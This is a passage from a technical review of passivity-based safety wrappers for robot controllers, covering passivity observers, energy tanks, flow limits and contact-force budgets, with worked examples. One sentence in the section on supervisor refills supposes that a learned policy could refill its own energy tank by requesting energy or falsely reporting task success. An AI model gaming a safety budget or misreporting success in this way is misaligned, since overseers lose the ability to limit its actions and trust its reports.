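where $E_s$ is a model of the energy stored behind the port. When $P$ is negative, a damper of $-P/v^2$ absorbs the difference. No credit builds up, and a lost data packet cannot corrupt the account. The cost is that the designer needs the model $E_s$, since otherwise a spring would look active every time it pushed back. The damper also has to switch off at zero speed to avoid dividing by zero.

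Ware and colleagues tested the damper on a force-feedback steering wheel at 100 Hz, with a simulated driver touching it lightly. One virtual wall had a damping of −10 N·s/m, so it pushed the wheel in its direction of travel. The wheel bounced off this wall energetically without the damper, but with it, the wheel bounced once, more weakly, and then settled into steady contact. They also misplaced the wall in the energy model by up to 10 cm, and in every case the tracking error was still smaller than without the damper.

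This tolerance follows partly from the inequality the damper enforces. If the damper keeps $fv\ge dE_s/dt$, the energy that has entered at the port is at least $E_s(t)-E_s(0)$, and therefore at least $-E_s(0)$, because $E_s$ is non-negative. This bound holds for any non-negative function of the state, even a physically wrong one. A poor model makes the damper act at the wrong times, but it does not break passivity. For a neural policy, a designer could choose any such function, though a bad choice might block much of the policy's intended behavior.

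### Energy between samples

The first observer has a more basic error, which the sampled wall exposes. It multiplies each new force by a velocity estimated from the last two positions. This pairs the force with the movement that has just ended, although the motors apply it during the next one.

For the 5 mm press at 0.1 m/s, the true account is −5 mJ. The same steps with the early pairing give +5 mJ, so the observer records energy absorbed when the wall has generated it. The exact account is easy to compute because the force is constant between readings:

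$$E(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(k-1)\,\big[x(k)-x(k-1)\big].$$

The energy calculation uses measured positions and needs no velocity estimate. But its result is available only at the end of each interval, so the damper has to correct for energy that has already reached the hand.

Ryu, Kim and Hannaford (2004), in *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments*, replaced the original definition with a more accurate one that does not assume constant velocity within a sample. They then demonstrated stable contact on Excalibur with a wall whose stiffness was 120,000 N/m.

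In the earlier tests, Hannaford and Ryu placed observers at several points in Excalibur's software and concluded that most of the generated energy came from friction compensation, a routine that pushes in the direction of motion to cancel the device's own friction. Such a routine certainly generates energy, but an observer with the early pairing would have understated the wall's contribution, so the wall may have mattered more than they thought.

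### Smoother damping

Hannaford and Ryu found that smoothing the velocity signal was a poor way to reduce chatter. A low-pass filter with a 17 Hz cutoff removed the noise, but its delay made contact unstable. With a 97 Hz cutoff, much vibration remained. Treating any velocity below a small threshold as zero worked better and greatly reduced the noise in the damper's output.

That threshold also makes the observer miss work done at low speed. If the threshold is 8 mm/s and a controller pushes with 100 N at 5 mm/s, the observer doesn't count the half watt the controller delivers. A learned policy that presses slowly and steadily could do this for minutes. With the position-based sum, the designer can apply the threshold to the damper alone, so the observer counts the slow work too.

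*Chattering-free time domain passivity approach* scales down the damping only below a velocity threshold. In a teleoperation test with delay, this method outperformed both the conventional one and a version that distorts what the operator feels by smoothing the force through a virtual mass and spring. Any excess energy that the weakened damper doesn't dissipate remains until the handle moves faster.

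Abrupt damping can also make the device itself vibrate. In *Time domain passivity control with reference energy following*, Ryu, Preusche and colleagues (2005) tried the method on a PHANToM, a commercial desktop haptic device. The damper stabilised contact but set off a high-frequency vibration in the mechanism. They replaced the fixed limit of zero with a reference curve that changes over time. The damper keeps the account close to this curve, so it removes energy in small amounts throughout the contact rather than only after a deficit appears. This gave smooth contact with a wall of 5,000 N/m stiffness. It also limits accumulated credit, because the account can no longer drift far above the curve. The original passivity condition still holds as long as the curve stays at or above zero.

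Later work addresses the same defect. *Adaptive Energy Reference Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Interfaces* adapts the reference curve to avoid sudden force changes when the environment is unknown. In 2025, more than two decades after the original method, Singh, Panzirsch and colleagues proposed another remedy in *Perceptual-based Method for Mitigating Force Chattering in Time Domain Passivity Approach*.

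### Two ports in teleoperation

A teleoperation system has one port where the operator holds a control arm and another where the remote arm touches its surroundings. Ryu, Kwon and Hannaford extended the observer to this case in *Stable Teleoperation with Time Domain Passivity Control* by adding the energy at both ports. Each port needs its own damper because a damper cannot absorb energy at a port that isn't moving. When the total is negative, the controller applies damping at whichever port is giving out energy, or at both.

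Hannaford and colleagues report tests of this design at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. The remote arm struck a steel wall with a stiffness of at least 150,000 N/m. Without dampers, contact was stable at 23 mm/s but unstable at 120 mm/s. With the dampers on, the arm settled after about seven bounces at the higher speed. The arm then slid along a diagonal wall at about 30 mm/s. It began to oscillate without the dampers and stayed on the surface with them, but their output again looked like noise at low speed.

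Ryu and Kim (2005), in *Time Domain Passivity Approach for Soft and Deformable Environments*, found that the same design interfered even when the system was already stable. When the remote arm moved freely and stably, the observer's energy total fell steadily. The software supplied energy to move the arm and the arm's friction absorbed it, but the observer measured energy only up to the software's output, so it counted that energy as generated. A damper that acted on this total would stop the remote arm from following the operator. When the arm pressed a soft sponge, contact was stable without the dampers, and switching them on distorted the force so much that the operator could no longer feel the sponge properly.

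Ryu and Kim moved the boundary of the account. They measured the contact force $f_e$ at the remote arm's tip and required only that the energy at the operator's port keep up with the energy at the contact:

$$\sum_k f_m(k)v_m(k)\;\ge\;\sum_k f_e(k)v_e(k),$$

where $f_m$ and $v_m$ are the force and velocity at the operator's port and $v_e$ is the velocity at the contact. This removed most of the unnecessary damping in both free motion and sponge contact. The new account no longer guarantees that the remote arm itself behaves well, so its position controller has to be stable on its own.

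The designer of a wrapper for a learned policy faces the same choice of where to measure energy. A measurement at the motor port includes all the energy that the policy uses to overcome the arm's own friction. Allowing for that friction gives the policy more freedom, but the guarantee then depends on a force sensor or a friction estimate. Hannaford and Ryu tried such an allowance on Excalibur, assuming 35 N·s/m of damping in the hand and device, and judged the improvement in performance to be small. Ryu and Kim's results suggest that the benefit is much larger when a motor has to move a whole arm.

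### The furniture-door study

Engineers still build the observer and damper into new systems. In *Trading Transparency for Stability*, Zhou and Li (2026) had operators use a haptic device to control a robot arm that opened the doors of unsecured cabinets on a table. If the arm pulls too hard, the cabinet slides or tips. Their main contribution is a filter that limits the pull to what friction and the cabinet's weight can resist, together with a guard force that warns the operator when the pull nears that limit.

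Zhou and Li specify a passivity observer at the operator's port that uses the position-based form of the energy sum. The damper acts every millisecond while the sum is below a small negative threshold. They prove that the complete system is passive if the door and furniture are passive, and that their filter never increases the damping required.

Five operators carried out 100 trials, 25 in each of four conditions. With both filter and guard, the cabinet moved by 0.9 mm on average and 96% of attempts succeeded. With a position-control baseline, it moved by 9.4 mm and 72% succeeded. These figures are evidence for the filter and guard, but none of the four conditions isolated the passivity damper's effect. Zhou and Li state that the experiments did not test the passivity proposition, because it is meant for communication links with delay and the link they used was local.

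The baseline's failures also took very little energy. Its average peak force was 30.6 N, so moving the cabinet by 9.4 mm took roughly 0.3 joules at most. A 10 kg arm carries that much kinetic energy when it moves at 0.25 m/s, and a passive arm may release all of it.

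## The energy tank

The tank's initial energy lets a controller do useful work before the wrapper intervenes. Energy tanks grew out of methods for moving energy from one part of a robot's motion to another.

### From rerouted energy to stored energy

*Port-Based Asymptotic Curve Tracking for Mechanical Systems* (Duindam and Stramigioli, 2004) presents a controller that makes a robot follow a curve without a fixed schedule, as when a tool traces the outline of a part. The controller divides the robot's kinetic energy into a share for motion in the desired direction and a share for all other motion. It transfers energy from the second share to the first, rather than removing it with a damper, so the first grows exactly as fast as the second shrinks. In a simulation of a two-joint arm, the hand converged to a circle while the total energy stayed constant. Califano and colleagues call this technique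 energy routing.

The 2004 controller could not store energy for later use. Duindam and Stramigioli left temporary storage to future work and pointed to a related controller by Li and Horowitz, which already stored energy in a simulated flywheel.

The first tank appeared two years later, in Secchi, Stramigioli and Fantuzzi's *Position drift compensation in port-Hamiltonian based telemanipulation* (2006). In the teleoperation systems they studied, the remote arm could end up out of position during contact, and correcting the error took energy that a passive controller did not have. But the controller's virtual damper was constantly discarding energy, so they stored part of it in a tank and used it for the correction. In their 2008 follow-up, *Compensation of position errors in passivity based teleoperation*, they stored all of the energy the damper discarded, along with the energy lost when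 data packets failed to arrive. When they simulated a link that lost one second of data, the remote arm reached the operator's position with the correction but stopped well away from that position without the correction.

These early tanks supplied the energy for one particular correction, but in later designs the tank supplies it for any command the controller issues, so it can be used as a wrapper.

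### Connecting the tank to the robot

The tank is a simulated energy store with a single state $x_t$. From here on, $T$ stands for the tank's energy and $\Delta t$ for the control period. The tank obeys

$$T=\tfrac12 x_t^2,\qquad \dot x_t=u_t,\qquad y_t=\frac{dT}{dx_t}=x_t.$$

The tank's energy changes at the rate $\dot T=x_t\dot x_t=y_tu_t$, so the input $u_t$ and the output $y_t$ form a power port, just as force and velocity do.

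Let $w$ be the torques that the controller wants to apply. Zanella and colleagues connect the tank to the arm's motor port as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tau_c\\ u_t\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0 & w/x_t\\ -w^\top/x_t & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\dot q\\ y_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is skew-symmetric (its transpose is its negative), so the connection it defines neither creates nor destroys energy.

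1. The top row gives $\tau_c=(w/x_t)\,y_t=w$. The robot receives exactly the command that the controller asked for.
2. The bottom row gives $u_t=-w^\top\dot q/x_t$, and therefore $\dot T=x_tu_t=-w^\top\dot q$. Every joule that the motors put into the robot leaves the tank.

For example, a tank that holds 8 J has $x_t=4$. A motor pushing with 10 N at 0.5 m/s delivers 5 W. The tank's input is then $-5/4=-1.25$, and its energy falls by $4\times1.25=5$ joules per second. If the motor pushes against the motion, the signs reverse and the tank gains energy.

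Passivity follows when one adds the tank's energy to the arm's mechanical energy $E$ and uses the arm's power balance from the first section:

$$\dot E+\dot T=\big(w^\top\dot q+F^\top\dot x-\dot q^\top D\dot q\big)-w^\top\dot q=F^\top\dot x-\dot q^\top D\dot q\;\le\;F^\top\dot x.$$

The arm and its tank are together passive at the contact port, with $E+T$ as the storage function. Because the command $w$ drops out, the proof holds for any $w$, whether it comes from a neural network or a spring law. If $E$ is measured from its minimum, whatever touches the arm can extract at most $E(0)+T(0)$ more energy than it puts in.

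The proof assumes that the motors deliver the torque $w$. Cao, Tang and Li (2026), in *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, simulated a joint that a motor drives through a spring. The commanded torque was limited to 60 N·m, but the spring delivered up to 73 N·m because the inner torque controller overshot. If the tank's energy were calculated from the commanded torque, it would miss the work done by the extra 13 N·m. On such a machine, the calculation should use the measured torque.

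### When the tank runs empty

The connection divides by $x_t$, so it becomes undefined when the tank is empty. Califano and colleagues illustrate this with a 1 kg mass that starts at rest, a constant force of 1 N and a tank that holds 1 J. After $t$ seconds the mass moves at $t$ metres per second and has a kinetic energy of $\tfrac12t^2$ joules. The tank has paid for all of it, so

$$T(t)=1-\tfrac12t^2.$$

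The tank is empty at $t=\sqrt2\approx1.41$ s. By then the mass has travelled 1 m.

In 2018 Zheng, Yuan and Huang proposed a tank with the energy function $T=e^{x_t}$. The connection then divides by $dT/dx_t=e^{x_t}$, which is never zero. But the tank still has to supply the energy for the same work, so its energy still falls as $1-\tfrac12t^2$, and the state $x_t=\ln(1-\tfrac12t^2)$ goes to minus infinity at 1.41 s.

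| Time (s) | Tank energy (J) | State if $T=\tfrac12x_t^2$ | State if $T=e^{x_t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −3.9 |
| 1.414 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | −8.1 |

Califano and colleagues conclude that the energy function only changes the scale for reading the tank's level. The exponential version also has no minimum at any finite state, so one can no longer use the total energy to prove that the system stays near a resting point.

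Because $x_t$ cancels in both of the steps above, a program can skip the division and subtract $w^\top\dot q\,\Delta t$ from $T$ in each period. $T$ still needs a lower limit, because without one the storage function has no lower bound and the passivity proof fails. Every tank therefore needs a rule for what happens when it runs low.

### Cutting, scaling or replacing the command

The simplest rule is an on-off gate. Califano and colleagues send $\alpha w$ to the motors and set $\alpha$ to zero when the tank is below a small threshold $\varepsilon$ and the command would not refill it. Otherwise $\alpha$ is one, so a command that brakes the robot always reaches the motors. Zanella and colleagues use a stricter gate that blocks every command once the tank has fallen to $\varepsilon$.

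The difference matters for a robot that is already moving. When the gate closes on the 1 kg mass, the force drops to zero but the mass keeps moving at about 1.4 m/s. The controller can still slow it down with the first gate, but with the stricter one the mass coasts until friction or an obstacle stops it. An arm whose gravity compensation also passes through the gate would sag under its own weight.

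The threshold has to be at least the energy the controller can use in one control period. A force of 100 N at 1 m/s uses 0.1 J in a millisecond, so a gate with a threshold of 0.01 J could close with the tank at -0.09 J. This weakens the bound by only 0.09 J, as long as the software keeps the negative value instead of resetting it to zero.

On-off gates can also chatter. Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues tested a tank with a threshold of 0.01 J on a seven-joint arm while a person pulled the hand away from its target (*Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, 2026). Once the tank was empty, the virtual spring holding the hand switched on and off at high frequency. This would be expected when the tank can refill, because a little returned energy lifts it above the threshold and restores the command, which then drains the tank again.

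Scaling avoids the all-or-nothing choice. If the command needs a power $P=w^\top\dot q>0$, the largest share of it that the tank can afford for one period is

$$\alpha=\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{T-\varepsilon}{P\,\Delta t}\Big).$$

Suppose the tank has 3 mJ above its threshold and the command is 10 N at 0.5 m/s. Applying this command for one millisecond takes 5 mJ, so $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the motor applies 6 N. That uses up the 3 mJ, and without a refill the next command is zero, so scaling softens only the last step. Scaling has an advantage over the gate when the tank is refilling. If 1 W flows in, scaling lets the command settle at a steady 1 W, whereas the gate would make it switch between 0 and 5 W.

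A gentler stop requires the controller to start reducing the command earlier. For instance, $\alpha$ could fall in proportion to the tank's level below 0.1 J. A 5 W command at constant speed would then fade with a time constant of 20 ms. The controller in *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) gradually withdraws its force command as the tank nears its lower limit. Ordinary impedance control stays active, so the robot still behaves like a spring and damper when the tank is low.

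The remaining option is to search for the affordable command nearest to the desired one. Benzi and Secchi (2021), in *An Optimization Approach for a Robust and Flexible Control in Collaborative Applications*, formulate this as a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve in every control period. For a robot that takes force commands, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, minimise the squared distance between the applied force $f$ and the desired force $f_d$ under the condition that the tank stays above its threshold. With the sign convention used here, the problem is

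$$\min_f\;\|f-f_d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad T-\Delta t\,f^\top\dot x\ge\varepsilon.$$

The constraint is linear in $f$, so the solution has a simple form. If the desired force is too expensive, the optimiser subtracts just enough force along the direction of motion,

$$f=f_d-\frac{f_d^\top\dot x-P_{\max}}{\|\dot x\|^2}\,\dot x,\qquad P_{\max}=\frac{T-\varepsilon}{\Delta t},$$

and leaves the force across the motion alone, because that force does no work.

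For example, a hand wipes a table at 0.5 m/s, pushing forward with 10 N and down with 10 N. If the tank can supply only 3 W, the nearest allowed command is 6 N forward and 10 N down, whereas scaling gives 6 N in both directions. If the tank is empty, the nearest allowed command still presses down with 10 N, but scaling removes all force.

Which is better depends on the task. The nearest command keeps the cloth pressed to the table, but it turns the total force from 45 to 59 degrees below the horizontal. Benzi and colleagues wanted to preserve direction for industrial work, so they restricted their optimiser to scaled versions of the desired force. They also note that this problem always has a solution, since zero force draws no energy from the tank. For a neural policy, either change produces a command that the policy did not output, and the tank's proof does not cover whether the task still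 succeeds.

Benzi and Secchi's earlier system takes velocity commands and tracks the energy exchanged at the contact port. In free motion the contact force is zero, so the tank loses no energy and never restricts the robot. This preserves performance between contacts, but it doesn't limit the kinetic energy the arm builds up before it hits something. A tank at the motor port loses that energy as the arm accelerates.

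### Refilling, caps and one-way accounts

The equations above already allow some refilling, because the tank gains energy whenever the motors brake the robot. Many designs also credit the tank with energy that damping removes. If the tank receives a fraction $\beta$ of the friction loss, the sum becomes

$$\dot E+\dot T=F^\top\dot x-(1-\beta)\,\dot q^\top D\dot q,$$

which still satisfies the passivity inequality for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The extra energy uses up the margin that friction would otherwise provide. It also has to be real. If the designer overestimates the friction, the tank receives credit for energy that the robot never lost, and the proof no longer holds. The loss in a virtual damper is easier to calculate, since the software sets the damping itself. But if the damper's torque is already part of $w$, the tank has already received that energy, and a separate credit would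 count it twice.

Refilling makes a tank last longer, but it also lets energy build up, as credit does in the observer. If a person pushes the robot back half a metre against a resistance of 20 N, the tank gains 10 J. Ten such pushes raise its energy from 2 J to 102 J. Mühlbauer and colleagues warn that this stored energy could cause violent and unexpected motion.

Designers therefore cap the tank's energy. Discarding energy never violates the passivity inequality, because it only lowers $E+T$. The tank in *A Hybrid Learning and Optimization Framework to Achieve Physically Interactive Tasks* (2022) has a switch that stops it from storing dissipated energy once it reaches a maximum level. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) sets both a lower and an upper limit on the energy in a flying robot's tank.

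*Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026) describes a more recent tank, for a robot guide dog, that enforces both limits in software. The program first calculates a trial value for the next tank level. If this value is below the minimum, the program blocks the operations that consume energy, then updates the real level. Energy from damping can therefore still enter a tank that is too low to supply those operations. The program also caps the level at its maximum.

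Zanella and colleagues go further and allow no refilling in their sampled tank for neural policies. They subtract the motors' work from the tank's level when the work is positive and ignore it when it is negative. The passivity proof still holds, because the energy that the motors take back counts as dissipated. But the starting level limits the total positive work that the tank records over the run, even if the robot returns energy in between.

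A one-way tank drains during repetitive work. Lifting a 1 kg tool by half a metre takes 4.9 J, and lowering it slowly returns the same amount. Ignoring friction, a two-way tank ends each cycle at the level where it began. A one-way tank loses 4.9 J per cycle, so a starting budget of 50 J covers ten lifts and runs out during the eleventh.

### How a tank differs from an observer with a damper

The two methods differ in their initial energy budget and in what the wrapper does when that budget runs out. In the previous section's example, the observer's damper immediately cancelled a 10 N push at 0.5 m/s. A tank holding 2 J would allow the same push for 0.4 seconds, then cut it off or scale it down.

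A gate or a scaling rule can only reduce or block the controller's command, so it does not produce the very large damping forces that an observer can require at low speed. But it cannot remove energy that is already in the robot. A damper pushes against the motion, so it can remove energy that the accounting missed, for example because the motors hold each command between samples. A tank can only record that energy afterwards and allow the controller less in the future.

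The nearest-command rule lies between the two methods. The force it subtracts is proportional to velocity, as in a damper. If $\varepsilon=0$ and the tank takes back all returned energy, the rule differs from Hannaford and Ryu's passivity controller only in its starting budget, and the two give the same force when the tank starts empty.

Mühlbauer and colleagues tested an energy tank and a passivity observer with a damper on the same robot. In one test, the software commanded a sudden increase in stiffness while the robot's hand was in contact with a hard surface. They measured passivity violations of 1.75 J without protection, 1.17 J with the tank, 1.01 J with the observer and damper, and about 0.02 J with their own method, which stores no energy for later.

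These numbers are consistent with the tank's guarantee. Mühlbauer and colleagues count a violation whenever the energy of the robot and its virtual springs rises faster than energy enters from outside at that moment. A tank is designed to permit such rises, and its proof includes the stored energy that supplies them. The test shows that a tank and an observer can release similar amounts of stored energy, and that a designer who wants no sudden release needs a stricter rule than either provides.

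### LocoPilot

*LocoPilot* (Langella, Minelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a tank to protect a person. The system collects demonstrations for training robot policies. The operator moves a leader arm by hand, and an identical arm on a four-legged robot follows it. Software estimates the contact torques on the follower arm and reproduces them at the leader arm, so the operator can feel what the robot touches.

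This feedback can inject energy into the operator's hand. The leader arm therefore has a tank $H$ that fills with the energy its damping $D_l$ removes and drains when the feedback torque $\tau_r$ does work on the arm:

$$\dot H=\dot q_l^\top D_l\dot q_l-\alpha\,\tau_r^\top\dot q_l.$$

The software caps $H$ and scales the feedback using the earlier rule with $\varepsilon=0$. Feedback that resists the operator's motion passes unchanged. Suppose one joint turns at 1 rad/s with a damping of 1 N·m·s/rad, and the feedback applies 3 N·m in the direction of motion. The damping supplies 1 W to the tank, but the feedback draws 3 W. Once the tank is empty, the software reduces the feedback to 1 N·m, which cancels the damping torque.

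Langella and colleagues prove passivity at the operator's port, using the leader arm's kinetic energy plus $H$ as the storage function. Errors in the estimated contact torque do not affect the proof, because the tank's energy balance uses the torque that the leader arm applies, whether or not it matches the real contact. These errors do make the feedback less accurate. When the robot held a 1.5 kg load, the estimated force was off by about 15% of the load's weight.

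The guarantee does not cover the robot. Langella and colleagues leave the follower's command unmodified so that the recorded actions match those a trained policy will later send. When the policy takes over, it replaces the leader arm and the teleoperation software, including the tank. In their trials, a vision-language-action model with 5.5 billion parameters controlled the robot and its arm without any energy accounting, and the robot sometimes walked in the wrong direction while carrying the cube. Their experiments tested position tracking, force estimation and the trained policy, but not the tank's effect on stability.

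## What an energy budget limits and what it leaves unlimited

The passivity proof for an energy tank holds for any finite starting level, which tank researchers regard as a serious weakness. Zanella and colleagues point out that a designer can always obtain the proof by putting a very large amount of energy in the tank. Every command then passes through unchanged until the tank runs low. In their view, such a tank is little more than a trick for proving passivity, and the robot can still show "practically unstable behaviors". Califano and colleagues add that the basic tank does not prevent all its energy from leaving within a very short time.

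Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*, gave 312 J to a policy that balances an 80 g pole on a 150 g cart. If the tank were the only limit and all of this energy became motion, the cart and pole would reach

$$v=\sqrt{\frac{2\times312}{0.23}}\approx 52\ \text{m/s}.$$

Limits other than the tank prevent anything like this on their equipment. In simulation they capped the motor's force at 15 N. They estimated the cart's friction at 5 N·s/m, so a steady push of 15 N cannot drive it faster than 3 m/s, and at that speed the cart and pole carry about 1 J. The cart also runs on a guide only 40 cm long. The force cap and friction limit the kinetic energy to about 1/300 of what the tank allows. Piccinelli and colleagues also warn that a tank with an arbitrarily high starting level may never intervene,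 even though the system is practically unstable.

### Task energy

Piccinelli and colleagues based the 312 J on the energy a conventional controller used for the same task. Such a figure approximates the task energy, the smallest budget with which a given controller finishes a given task without emptying the tank. Schindlbeck and Haddadin introduced the term in 2015. Task energy depends on the accounting rule as well as the task. The ten tool lifts in the previous section have a task energy of 49 J with a one-way tank and 4.9 J with a two-way tank.

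For a trained policy, Zanella and colleagues estimate it by experiment. They run the policy without the gate and add up the positive work of the motors over each episode, which is one complete attempt at the task:

$$\hat e=\sum_{k}\max\!\big(0,\;w_k^\top(q_{k+1}-q_k)\big).$$

Here $w_k$ is the torque during control period $k$, and $q_{k+1}-q_k$ is the joint movement in that period. They repeat this for many episodes (100 for a simulated arm that opens a door), take the largest total and fill the tank slightly above it. A tank filled this way also works as an alarm. If it runs empty, the policy has used more energy than in any of those episodes, perhaps because the door is jammed or someone is holding the arm.

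The designer can calculate the alarm's false-alarm rate. If a new episode is statistically like the first 100, it has a 1 in 101 chance of using more energy than all of them. A tank filled to exactly the maximum from those episodes would interrupt about 1% of normal runs, or three a day for a robot that opens 300 doors a day. Adding a margin reduces the interruptions but loosens the limit. The trials also don't show how much energy is needed for doors stiffer than those in the simulation. The alarm detects only excess energy use, so a policy that turns the wrong handle with ordinary effort doesn't trigger it.

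A more basic difficulty is that a task can consume far more energy than the arm can safely carry. In the earlier wiping example, moving the cloth 5 metres takes 50 J, which friction normally turns into heat. If the cloth slides off the edge, whatever energy is left in the tank can become motion, and 50 J would bring a 10 kg arm to 3.2 m/s.

### Flow limits

At 0.5 m/s, the same wipe needs only 5 W. A flow limit uses this fact by capping how fast energy may leave the tank. Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin added such a limit in 2018 in what they called valve-based tanks. Michel, Saveriano and Lee (2024), in *A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions*, write the valve as a factor that scales the command:

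$$\alpha=\begin{cases}P_{\max}/P & \text{if } P>P_{\max},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad P=w^\top\dot q.$$

Suppose the cloth slides off the table and the policy reacts by pushing with 100 N. Without a flow limit, the 10 kg arm uses 50 J in 0.27 seconds and reaches 3.2 m/s. With a limit of 6 W, it gains only 1.6 J in that time and moves at about 0.76 m/s. It would need more than eight seconds to use the full 50 J, which gives a person or a monitoring program time to stop it. The budget is still needed because a free arm that draws 6 W for long enough gains all the energy in the tank.

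The outflow can also help a robot detect changes in its surroundings. Califano and colleagues describe a flying robot that presses on surfaces and treats a sharp rise in the power flowing out of its tank as a sign that it has lost contact.

A fixed limit has to allow for the most demanding moment of the task, so it is loose the rest of the time. In *Power Flow Regulation, Adaptation, and Learning for Intrinsically Robust Virtual Energy Tanks* (2019), Shahriari and colleagues instead regulate the power between the tank and the robot to follow a reference curve during the task, and they learn the curve's parameters conservatively. This improved performance in experiments with a Franka Emika Panda arm on a force-based interaction task. One task on one arm doesn't show how well a learned curve works for other tasks, and a curve learned from normal runs may also block a policy that legitimately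 needs more power than usual.

Designers have since applied both limits to learned policies. The wrapper in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) scales the command so that it exceeds neither a power cap nor the energy left in the tank. But it uses the absolute value of power, so it treats braking like pushing. If a 10 kg arm moves at 1 m/s, a braking force of 50 N stops it within 10 cm. With a cap of 5 W on absolute power, the arm needs 67 cm to stop. Braking also drains this tank, and once the tank is empty, the policy cannot brake at all. The valve formula above avoids the problem because $P$ is negative during braking, which leaves $\alpha$ at one.

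### Refills by a supervisor

A robot that wipes tables all day eventually empties any tank sized for one table and needs refills from the supervisor. Califano and colleagues say that passivity "breaks down" here, since every refill raises the limit on the total energy. With 50 J for each of 200 tables, the refills add up to 10,000 J, which is enough to accelerate the 10 kg arm to 45 m/s and therefore too high to be a useful limit for the whole day's work.

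Capping the energy at each refill restores part of the passivity guarantee. If the supervisor refills the tank only until the tank and the arm together hold 50 J, the arm can never carry more than 50 J, however many refills it has had, unless something outside pushes it. Whatever the arm touches can still receive up to 50 J after every refill. With one refill every two minutes, that limits the average power it receives to about 0.4 W. An object with enough friction loses energy faster than that and settles. A nearly frictionless spring can accumulate energy over many refills, so the growing oscillation that passivity was meant to exclude can return, though it grows more slowly.

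Much therefore depends on what triggers a refill. If the supervisor refills the tank whenever it runs low, the tank never stops the policy and only the flow limit remains. It is stricter to refill the tank only after a separate sensor confirms that a table is clean, because a policy that moves a lot without finishing soon runs out of energy. The check has to be independent of the policy, which could otherwise refill the tank itself by requesting energy or reporting success.

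Califano and colleagues expect designers to work out such rules case by case, and they ask which complex tasks the framework is still worth using for. The rule can be simple for repeated work with a clear end to each cycle. It is much harder to write for a household robot doing open-ended work, because the robot's next task may legitimately need ten times as much energy as the last.

### Passive but dangerous

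Even a well-chosen budget with a flow limit restricts only energy and power. Califano and colleagues reject the common claim that passivity is necessary for safety. They argue that safety has no general mathematical definition because it depends on the task, the machine and the hazards under consideration. An electric toothbrush, for example, is harmless even though it is active. Passive devices can also cause harm, as a set mousetrap does when it releases the energy stored in it.

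Energy determines force only when one knows the stiffness of whatever the robot presses. If the object behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, an energy $E$ compresses it until the force is

$$f=\sqrt{2kE}.$$

One joule produces 224 N at a stiffness of 25 N/mm and 447 N at 100 N/mm. A flow limit doesn't do much to restrict force, because power is force times velocity. A limit of 5 W allows 50 N at 0.1 m/s and 500 N at 0.01 m/s. When the hand stops moving, the power is zero at any force, so an arm that has trapped someone's fingers against a table can keep pressing with 200 N for an hour without taking anything from the tank.

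Cutting needs little energy too. A blade that meets 5 N of resistance over 4 cm uses 0.2 J. In other accidents, the energy comes from outside the motors. A gripper uses a fraction of a joule to open, but a 2 kg load that it drops from one metre lands with about 20 J. Placing the wrong medicine on a tray also takes as much work as placing the right one, so an energy budget does not prevent errors in choosing a target.

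Califano and colleagues also criticise the practice of starting with a passive controller, adding a safety rule that destroys its passivity, and then using a tank to restore it. They question why a tank is needed if the safety rule already makes the command safe. One answer is that the two protect against different hazards. For example, a rule that limits collision force does not prevent oscillation against an unfamiliar spring. But this justifies the tank only if the designer has identified that second hazard. Califano and colleagues would rather use tanks mainly to observe energy and power, and would relax the passivity requirement to improve safety and performance.

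### A budget derived from contact limits

Benzi and colleagues derive the budget from limits on human contact. ISO/TS 15066 is an international technical specification for robots that work next to people. One of the modes it describes, power and force limiting, permits contact as long as force and pressure stay below values based on pain thresholds for each part of the body. The specification treats the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$ and converts the force limit into an energy:

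$$E_{\max}=\frac{f_{\max}^2}{2k}.$$

It then converts this energy into a speed limit, on the assumption that all the kinetic energy of the relative motion goes into the body part:

$$\tfrac12\mu v_{\max}^2=E_{\max},\qquad v_{\max}=\frac{f_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\Big(\frac1{m_h}+\frac1{m_r}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $m_h$ is the mass of the body part, and $m_r$ is half the robot's moving mass plus its payload. Benzi and colleagues argue that using this value for $m_r$ often makes robots needlessly slow. The mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, and it can be much smaller than $m_r$.

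Their tank skips the speed calculation and limits the arm's kinetic energy $H$ directly. The designer sets the starting level to

$$T(0)=E_{\max}-H(0)+\varepsilon.$$

In free motion, the arm gains only the energy that the tank loses, and the tank never falls below $\varepsilon$, so the arm's energy $H$ cannot exceed $E_{\max}$. The controller does not need to know the arm's mass. When a different part of a person's body becomes the closest to the arm, the software changes $\varepsilon$ to make more or less energy available.

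Benzi and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a seven-joint KUKA arm. For a person's chest, they list a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an energy limit of 1.6 J, and calculate a speed limit of 0.29 m/s. The tank let the arm move faster than that while its kinetic energy stayed below 1.6 J, so they conclude that the speed limit is conservative.

However, the comparison is unfair because the simulation bases the speed limit on 140 N and the tank's limit on twice that force. By the formula above, 140 N corresponds to 0.39 J, and the tank's 1.6 J corresponds to about 280 N. The two forces probably differ because the specification allows more force in a brief impact than in sustained clamping. With 280 N in both, the speed limit would be about 0.59 m/s. The simulation does not show how much of the tank's advantage would remain.

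Another of their observations is more robust. Later in the motion, the nearest body part was the shoulder, with limits of 2.5 J and 0.37 m/s. The arm's kinetic energy reached 2.5 J while the hand was moving more slowly than 0.37 m/s, because other parts of the arm were also moving, so a limit on hand speed alone would not have caught this.

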